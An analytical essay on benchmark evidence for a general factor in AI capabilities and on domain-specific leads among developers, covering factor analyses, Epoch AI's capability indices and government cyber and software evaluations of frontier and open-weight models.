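It is possible to remove the effect of time from a larger sample. Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores were missing. To avoid the gaps, his main analysis used 19 models that had scores on all five of these benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (contest mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond. The first component explained 90% of the variance.

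Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and measured how far each model scored above or below it. The first component of these differences explained 77% of the variance. Models that scored above the line in school arithmetic usually did so in programming too (a correlation of 0.90), and less reliably on the hard science questions (0.47). So release dates inflate the general factor but don't fully explain it.

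He also ran the analysis separately for four periods, this time without GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall to developers' methods diverging. He argues that in 2023 they all relied on larger models and more data, and that they later diverged, with specialised training for code and models that reason at length before answering. If he is right, the leading models are becoming less alike, which would matter for how many frontiers there are. But the evidence is thin, because the last period has only four models and four benchmarks, too few for any significance test, and he found no statistically significant second component in any of the samples large enough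 to test.

The lower figure could also have more ordinary causes. The period from April to September 2024 is half as long as the one before it, so its models cover a narrower range of ability, which alone would lower the figure. Scores on the older benchmarks were also nearing their ceiling by then. Krakauer estimates that MMLU scores level off at about 94%.

His further claim that abilities trade off against each other is weaker still. After he subtracted the first component from the scores on all five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this follows from the subtraction itself. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others. For five equally variable remainders, the average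 correlation is −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whether or not there is any real trade-off. Contest mathematics and science questions were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school arithmetic and programming (0.53), and these pairs are more informative.

Size, like time, could produce a general factor, because larger models tend to be better at everything. Kearns examined this in 4,395 open-weight models, the largest of which have over a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. The tests were 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, which include logic puzzles, reading tables and spotting sarcasm. Kearns used factor analysis, which is related to principal component analysis but sets aside the part of each score specific to one test. One dominant factor explained 72% of the variance the tests shared, and size accounted for just under half of the differences between models on that factor.

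Kearns then adjusted the calculation for each model's size and modeled scores with an S-shaped curve, which flattens near 0% and 100%, instead of a straight line. Three factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was a stand-in for size. But a version that used the S-shaped curve and ignored size produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the split seems to come mostly from the curve. A simpler check gives a better idea of how much size matters. Removing the effect of size from the scores lowered the average rank correlation between the 19 tests from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the general factor but leaves much of it unexplained.

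The sample consists of open-weight models, so it excludes the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It is good evidence about what makes up a general factor, but not direct evidence about the leading models.

### One factor, or three, or four

Other studies have found different numbers of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three, interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a general factor and a narrower one for knowledge and reading. It covered 591 models, the number left after removing near-copies from 3,862 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama,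 Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single general factor.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor (about 66%) and one narrower factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component: 90%, or 77% without the time trend |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | One dominant factor (72%), or three with the S-shaped curve |
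| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One general factor |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because some are shares of all the variance and others only of the variance the tests have in common. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because the three factors Burnell and colleagues found are correlated (comprehension and reasoning at 0.51, for example), so a general factor could sit above them, as it does in the standard theory of human abilities. They acknowledge that their sample was small for the method and that the fit statistics for the three factors were poor.

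The ADeLe Team, researchers with their own method of profiling models, attributes the conflicting counts to the samples. Factor analysis detects only abilities that vary within a sample, so an ability that every model has, or that none has, produces no factor. Psychologists keep finding the same factors in people because the human population changes slowly, but the population of AI models changes every few months. The team also thinks the benchmarks in these studies cover too little, and notes that Epoch AI's component analysis used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

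I find this convincing as far as it goes, but one of the team's arguments mixes up two meanings of "jagged". They write that it is inconsistent to believe both that models have one to three underlying abilities and that their abilities are jagged. The two beliefs are consistent if "jagged" means uneven compared with people, because a weakness that all models share doesn't show up in a factor analysis, however far below human performance the models are.

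The ADeLe Team instead fixes a list of 18 abilities in advance, rates how much of each a task demands, and uses a model's successes and failures to estimate how much of each it has. The result doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample, but it does depend on which abilities are chosen. The team's published profiles cover 15 models, the newest from around the start of 2025, so they can't show who leads in what today.

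The most ambitious recent attempt is a version of the ECI from the start of September 2026 that estimates four abilities per model instead of one. It also includes people with different levels of expertise as test-takers. Each benchmark draws on the abilities to different degrees, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The makers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests).

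Only 6% of the cells in their table had a score, about six per test-taker. With so little data, many combinations of abilities fit equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. The makers had to add assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything. The runs still split into two groups, so the makers also assumed that each new model in a family is probably better than the previous one. All the runs then agreed on what the four abilities were, but four of the ten still disagreed with the rest about where people and 18 older or smaller models stood on agentic capabilities. The results for frontier models were unaffected.

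The version with four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than the version with one. This is evidence against a single factor, but part of the improvement probably comes from including people, who differ from models in which tests they find hard. The "legacy QA" ability partly reflects when models were released, because no frontier model has taken the tests that define it most clearly. The version also assumes that each release improves on the last, which builds some of the general trend into the result. Four abilities describe that table of people and models reasonably well, but that doesn't mean there are four separate frontiers between developers.

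### Deep or contingent

The general factor is real, but it is weaker among models of the same age than the headline percentages suggest. Whether a developer can lead in one domain without leading in the others depends heavily on why the factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possibilities.

In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated. A developer can improve its model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. Early language models looked like this, because training them to predict the next word of ordinary web text was enough for them to beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

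In the "contingent" world, abilities are independent, so a developer has to improve each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers pay to improve all those abilities at once. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, fits this world because it played better than any human but couldn't do anything else.

Both worlds produce nearly the same table of scores, so we can't tell from the size of the first component which one we live in. Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnell and colleagues found an older example among 29 models. Those with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50).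 If one ability drove everything, it would be hard to explain why a developer's choice was associated with opposite changes in two abilities. But these are correlations in a small sample, and the models differed in other ways too.

Epoch AI thinks that what developers spend money on is better evidence than scores. Developers invest heavily in specialised training data, including simulated workplaces where models can practise for particular industries, and they would have less reason to if general improvement were enough. But this practice could also generalise. Training on accounting tasks might make a model better at legal ones, and the spending would look the same.

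One way to tell whether we are in the deep world or the contingent world would be to test models on something unusual that they can't have trained for. The results should follow general capability closely only in the deep world. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also get the most attention, which creates a selection effect.

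Haznitrama and colleagues have come fairly close to such a test. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: abstract pattern puzzles, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and a card game in which the player has to notice when the sorting rule changes. They gave these to ten models, including some from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The results correlated with the models' scores on standard benchmarks, but the tests also measured something those benchmarks miss. On the box search with images, scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1, although the best models had little trouble with the standard text version. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score on the easy image version, while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 0.41 and varied widely between identical runs.

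This is consistent with a mix of general ability and abilities that developers have to build separately. The evidence isn't decisive, because the ten models differ in age and size, which brings back the problem of range, and the tests are so well known that the training data probably includes descriptions of them. Developers could run a much cleaner experiment by training two copies of a model, giving one extra practice in a single domain, and measuring the effect on all other domains.

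Even if developers had to invest in each ability separately, different developers would not necessarily lead in different areas, because one with enough money could lead in all of them. Split leads are more likely when developers have similar budgets and different priorities.

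## How far each developer departs from its overall score

A developer's specialisation shows most directly in the difference between its model's level in one domain and its overall level. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives models separate scores for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, on a scale comparable to that of the overall index. A model that scores higher in a domain than overall is better there than its general level would suggest. The comparison needs only one model, so it works even though there are few frontier developers.

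### From benchmark scores to a domain value

The overall index and its domain versions rely on the same formula, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 0.2, a model 5 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 10 points above should score 88%. The curve flattens near the top. Models 15 and 20 points above the difficulty should score 95% and 98%, so an easy benchmark is a poor way to tell which is stronger.

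For a domain index, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the overall index and re-estimates only the capabilities, using scores on that domain's benchmarks. It chooses the capabilities that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores.

Suppose the maths index had two benchmarks, with difficulties of 150 and 165 and slopes of 0.2. A model that scored 88% on the first and 27% on the second would get a maths value of 160, because the formula predicts those two scores for a capability of 160. If the same model did worse on other benchmarks, its overall score might be 155.

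Epoch AI interprets an overall score of 155 and a maths score of 160 to mean that the model does maths as well as a typical model with an overall score of 160. The model's performance outside maths must be below 155, because the overall score includes maths. If maths made up a quarter of the overall score, the rest would be at about 153. Epoch AI finds that the highest overall score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 5-point difference equals about four months of progress.

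Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks for a domain value, compared with four for the overall score, so a domain value can rest on very little evidence. To get a 90% interval, Epoch AI randomly redraws the model's benchmark results many times, with repeats allowed, and estimates the capability again each time. With two benchmarks, about half of these draws contain one benchmark twice and omit the other. The interval therefore covers at least roughly the range between the values that the two benchmarks imply separately.

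Epoch AI then rescales the scores in each domain so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as they do on the overall index. This makes it impossible to compare long-run progress across domains. If the two models were 26 points apart in maths before rescaling and 16 in software, models would have improved much more in maths, but the gap would become 20 points in both. The rescaled scores would still show a sudden jump by one model, or a developer's models moving from below their overall scores to above them.

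The rescaling leaves the two reference models with no departure in any domain, whatever their real strengths, and this also affects how specialised other models look. If GPT-5 scored 153 in maths before rescaling and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 127, a third model with 150 both overall and in maths would drop to just under 148 in maths and look slightly weak there. The order of the models within maths would stay the same. Comparing domain values is therefore a safer way to find out who leads in a domain than comparing departures.

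### Claude in software and mathematics

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) applied this method to every Anthropic model with at least two benchmarks in each domain. Claude's software value was above its overall score in most generations, including recent ones. Its maths value was below its overall score, but the gap was larger for earlier models. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the two were within one point of each other.

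A one-point difference is too small to count as a weakness. The overall scores of these two models, 155.0 and 155.9, have 90% intervals more than three points wide, and the maths scores are based on fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI says only that the gap "may be narrowing", and the data don't support a much stronger claim.

This finding is similar to the "Claudiness" in Epoch AI's component analysis, but it isn't independent confirmation of it, because both come from the scores behind the ECI. It does add that Anthropic's models nearly caught up with their general level in maths while still exceeding it in software, so a strength in one domain doesn't seem to have required a weakness in the other.

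The use of GPT-5 as a reference model may explain part of Claude's earlier weakness in maths. If GPT-5 was unusually good at maths, fixing its score at 150 would hide that strength and make Claude models of the same level look worse. The other reference model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was at the opposite end of the Claudiness pattern. Claude's strength in software could also be partly a measurement effect, because developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

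Later results suggest that Claude's weakness in maths has gone, at least on very hard problems. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Epoch AI measured Fable 5 at 88% on FrontierMath Tier 4, one of the benchmarks with a large negative weight in Claudiness, using its own standard harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about 75%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% early in the year. Fable 5's release in June therefore also seems to have interrupted OpenAI's lead in mathematics.

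### When a departure becomes a lead

A model can be better at software than its overall score suggests and still trail a rival in software. Its score in a domain is its overall score plus its departure in that domain, so it leads there only if its departure exceeds the rival's by more than the rival's lead in overall score. If developer A's model is 1 point behind developer B's overall but its software departure is 2 points higher, it leads in software by 1 point. If it is 7 points behind overall, the same difference in departure leaves it 5 points behind in software.

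The table compares Epoch AI's software values from July 2026, at the release of Claude Opus 5, with its overall scores. The software values are reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The overall scores, in the right-hand column, come from a later edition of Epoch AI's list, which includes models released in August.

| Model | Overall, July | Software, July | Overall, later edition (90% interval) |
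|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 161 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 159 | 161 | 161.6 (158.9–164.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | First (no figure) | First (no figure) | 161.1 (158.7–164.4) |

In July, Opus 5 scored 2 points higher in software than overall, and Fable 5 scored the same in both. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than either in software, so Claude's specialisation did not give Anthropic the software lead on this index.

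These figures are not precise enough to settle the order. When Epoch AI recalculated its scores, Opus 5 gained more than 2 points overall, which is more than the gap between its software and overall scores, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from first to third of the three. The recalculation also put Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in June, whereas the earlier estimates had put OpenAI ahead. All the intervals overlap, so neither version shows convincingly which company led.

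The software index also leaves out some evidence for Anthropic's lead. Epoch AI uses only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1, which excludes leaderboards with Elo-style ratings, such as Arena's for front-end design, where Anthropic had its clearest lead in November.

Epoch AI's written finding covers only Anthropic, so it does not show whether Google's models have a specialisation of their own. Google's highest overall score by early August 2026 was 154.6, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. To match the two Claude models in software, Google would have needed a software value more than 6 points above that score, which is over three times Opus 5's departure from its own overall score. At that time, OpenAI and Anthropic were close enough for small differences in emphasis to split the domains between them, but Google was too far behind. Google's later Gemini 4 models have done much better on other rankings.

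An experiment with newly invented games gives a comparison that includes Google. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, had twelve models play one another at 50 betting games. A program generated the games, which resemble poker with unfamiliar rules, so the models could not have memorised how to play them. The researchers estimated each model's strength in chips per game:

| Model | Strength | 95% interval |
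|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |

Fable 5.1 did no better than Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper Anthropic model from February with an overall ECI of 152. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than both, although its ECI is about 8 points below that of Fable 5, the model that Fable 5.1 replaced. This suggests that Claude is weaker at strategic games than its overall ECI would imply. But Fable 5.1 played only a few opponents, so its interval is wide and overlaps those of both Google models.

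Shadarevian and colleagues also measured how much a model's advantage changes from game to game. After correcting for noise, this variation was about a third as large as the variation in general strength between models. It rose to about two thirds when they left out Llama 3.3 70B, by far the weakest player, although the interval was wide (0.14 to 1.31). This rise is expected from restriction of range, because the remaining models are closer in general strength. They found no significant similarity between any two models' results after removing the largest common factor, so they found nothing in these games like the profile that Claude models share in software.

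### The Cyber ECI

Epoch AI had to build its cybersecurity index differently because the overall index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. It added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks, re-estimated all the difficulties and slopes jointly, and then followed its usual procedure for a domain. A model can therefore have a cybersecurity value without an overall score.

The index first appeared in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a newsletter from June. It examined Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released in April only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Epoch AI drew a straight line through the progress in cyber scores since early 2025 and estimated how many months ahead of it each model was:

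| Model | Months ahead of trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April version) | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |

Both models were clearly ahead of the trend, but the distance between them is less certain. The 90% interval for the 4-month difference just includes zero if the errors are independent, which is doubtful because both estimates use the same benchmark difficulties. Epoch AI nevertheless calls Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a known weakness. Much of Mythos Preview's improvement came from large jumps on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two newer tests of that skill on which models can still score higher.

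Some critics had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI thinks many of them were looking at an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others relied on benchmarks that both models had nearly completed. About 5% of the problems in CyberGym have descriptions too vague to solve reliably, so Epoch AI treats 95% as a perfect score. For ExploitGym it uses 65%, because the test's makers estimated that only 60–70% of the 898 weaknesses allow the kind of attack the test demands. Any ceiling of 50% or more gives similar results.

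The newsletter mentions about 15 benchmarks, but it is probably describing the same collection as the figure of 34. Its appendix lists 15 suites, which contain exactly 34 separately scored parts. These include six from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and 15 from OpenAI's internal "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks to break into. Nearly half of the added benchmarks are therefore OpenAI's tests of its own models, which help rank those models against one another but are much less useful for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic.

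The collection also mostly tests attack skills. Only one suite, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, explicitly tests defence, and the best models had nearly completed every benchmark Epoch AI found for discovering weaknesses in source code. A high index score is therefore best read as a measure of skill at building exploits and breaking into simulated networks.

A model that is better at everything will be ahead of the cyber trend without being specialised in cybersecurity. Epoch AI lists no overall score for Mythos Preview, so there is nothing to subtract from its cyber value. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* provides separate evidence for the jump. It measures how long a cyber task models can complete, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are well above AISI's earlier trends.

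One of the 15 suites allows a fairer comparison with other developers. CyScenarioBench, made by the security firm Irregular, measures how often a model completes a whole attack, and Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that results from different companies are comparable. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of attempts and Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. Meta's Muse Spark, released a day after Mythos Preview, never succeeded. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored zero, but it was almost five months older than Mythos Preview. Anthropic was therefore far ahead of Meta in this kind of work in the spring of 2026, but the test can't measure the size of the lead, because any model well below its difficulty would score zero.

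### The jaggedness index

Epoch AI's indices compare models with one another, and they count a benchmark as difficult if AI systems do poorly on it. The jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues instead compares models with people. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide the difference by the human standard deviation to get a z-score.

They then limit each z-score to a range such as −3 to 3, so any value above 3 becomes 3. Without this clipping, a single task on which a model is vastly better than people could dominate the calculation. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores:

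J = √( (1/N) × Σ(z − z̄)² )

N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the clipped z-scores. J is 0 for a smooth profile and can't exceed 3 when the z-scores are clipped at −3 and 3.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models, using the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Humans average 6.24 out of 15 on AIME (standard deviation 3.5) and 64.2% on the puzzles (standard deviation 22.8 points).

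| Model | AIME score | z, maths | Puzzle score | z, visual reasoning | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the maths z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99. With only two tasks, the index J is half the difference between the two z-scores. They are 3.01 apart, so J is about 1.5. J fell by about 0.6 from one model to the next because Gemini improved much more on the puzzles than in maths.

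The example has only two tasks because it is meant to illustrate the method. Morris and colleagues leave measuring particular models to future research and say they don't endorse these two benchmarks. A fuller version would need a human average and standard deviation for every task, from comparable groups of people. The two baselines in the example aren't comparable, because the paper treats the AIME figures as those of experts and the puzzle figures as those of people in general. Against ordinary adults, both models would almost certainly reach the limit of 3 in maths, and the index would then be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

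A model with perfect scores on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and so an index of 0.47. It would count as jagged only because people's scores are spread differently on the two tests. As models approach full marks, their indices will all approach 0.47, even if their abilities differ in ways the tests can no longer detect.

The distance between developers can grow while every model becomes more even across domains, so a fall in the index doesn't show whether that distance has changed. Suppose two developers' models both have z-scores of 2 in maths and −1 in visual reasoning. Each has an index of 1.5, and neither leads in either domain. A year later, one model has 2.3 in maths and 0.5 in visual reasoning, and the other has the reverse. The index has fallen to 0.9 for both, but each developer now leads the other by 1.8 standard deviations in one domain.

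The same formula could measure how developers differ in specialisation if the averages and standard deviations came from rival models instead of people. Epoch AI already does something similar when it estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of other models.

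## Government tests that measure the gap domain by domain

Epoch AI's indices rely heavily on scores that developers and other testers produced under different conditions. Government agencies can run every model themselves, with the same tools and budget, and can include questions that no developer has seen. Two agencies publish such results, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AISI. They mostly compare Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones, but their results also allow a comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic.

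### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of them were held-out. One was a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. The other was PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, where a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The cyber test consisted of 285 hard "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

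| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's gap to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% | 39 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% | 7 |
| PortBench (software, held-out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% | 34 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% | 5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% | 6 |
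| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, held-out) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% | 33 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% | 0 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% | 3 |

DeepSeek's cyber score is an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and inferred the rest.

GPT-5.5 scores higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight of the nine tests and ties on the other. Claude Opus 4.6 trails DeepSeek by 1 to 5 points on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. Those gaps are small enough to be chance, but which of the two models ranks higher overall depends on how much weight mathematics gets.

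CAISI combines each model's scores into one number with a formula like the ECI's, but simpler, because it has no slope and applies to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It then converts that number to an Elo-like scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 gets 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 gets 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro gets 800 and GPT-5.4 mini gets 749, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a task. CAISI concludes that DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind the frontier because it performs at roughly the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that much earlier.

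This calculation gives each model a single capability score, so it cannot show that a developer is far behind in cyber but level in mathematics. The result also depends on the weights, and CAISI counts each domain equally, although the table has three mathematics tests and only one each for cyber and abstract puzzles. A plain average of the last column, a simpler method than CAISI's, puts DeepSeek 20 points behind if every domain counts equally and 14 points behind if every test does.

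The spread in the last column nevertheless exaggerates how uneven DeepSeek is. If DeepSeek were 460 points behind on everything, it would have an 88% chance on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, a gap of 11 percentage points, and a 22% chance on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80% of the time, a gap of 58 percentage points. The mathematics tests, at the level of advanced high school competitions, are easy for all four models.

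GPT-5.4 mini is a useful comparison because it is a smaller American model at about DeepSeek's overall level. DeepSeek scores 3 to 7 points higher in mathematics, and the two are within 3 points of each other on every other test given to both. DeepSeek therefore has a modest strength in mathematics for its general level, and most of the rest of its profile is what one would expect from a weaker model.

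### Months behind and points behind

Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, had a more divided profile. CAISI (2025) tested it in November 2025 against two older American models:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6% | 66.7% | 50.5% |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5% | 46.9% | 40.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0% | 66.7% | 56.2% |
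| GPQA (science) | 86.9% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9% | 66.7% | 84.3% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8% | 82.2% | 93.1% |

Kimi's lead over GPT-5 on SMT 2025 was less than one of the test's 58 problems. Moonshot's model had a much larger lead over Anthropic's Opus 4 in mathematics, at 11 and 18 points, but trailed it by 7 to 16 points in cyber and software.

In June 2026 another Chinese company, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber ability. The lag was therefore about six months overall and four months in cyber.

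A developer can be only a few months behind in a domain and still score far below the leaders. Cyber was one of the domains where GLM-5.2's raw scores were furthest behind. It solved 39% of the capture-the-flag challenges, against 71% for GPT-5.5, while the two were within 2 points of each other on every mathematics test. A lag in months measures how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level, but not how much they have improved since. American models improved very quickly at cyber in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so a follower that matches a February model is only four months behind but well below the leaders.

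### British tests of open-weight models

UK AISI has measured the same lag with its own tests, which cover only cyber. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that recent open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI uses two kinds of test. Its narrow tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as finding weaknesses in software or breaking codes, at four levels of difficulty from "technical non-expert" to "expert". AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

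On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier. DeepSeek's lag there was therefore more than seven months, longer than the headline range suggests.

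AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. When a model stalls partway through one, the results don't show whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't sustain a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

It warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from these results. In CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2, for example, the four-month lag in cyber differs from the overall lag by about two months.

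AISI did not know whether open-weight developers would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Later in July the two agencies tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published the results in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2 on "The Last Ones", reaching step 17 on average compared with step 11, and completed the attack in one of ten runs. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, where models try to build attacks on 41 known weaknesses in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those American models could run any code they liked on the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never could. Three months after the April jump,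 the strongest open-weight model had not matched it.

### OpenAI against Anthropic

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 also includes scores for three American models. CAISI switched off the filters that OpenAI and Anthropic place around their models, so refusals should affect these scores less than those on public leaderboards. The table leaves out the three mathematics tests, on which every model scored at least 95%. The margins are standard errors.

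| Benchmark | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| PortBench (software, held-out) | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 83.0 ± 2.7 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |
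| GPQA Diamond (science) | 92.9 ± 1.8 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |

Neither Anthropic's Mythos Preview nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is ahead on every test, even within cybersecurity. Mythos Preview leads by 16 points on ExploitBench, which tests building exploits, and GPT-5.5 leads by 5 points on capture-the-flag challenges. Only the ExploitBench gap is convincing, because the 5-point gap is little more than one standard error of the difference.

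Most customers could not use Mythos Preview and were choosing between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Even within software engineering, which of the two is better depends on the test. Opus 4.8 leads by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified but trails by 17 on PortBench, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce either gap.

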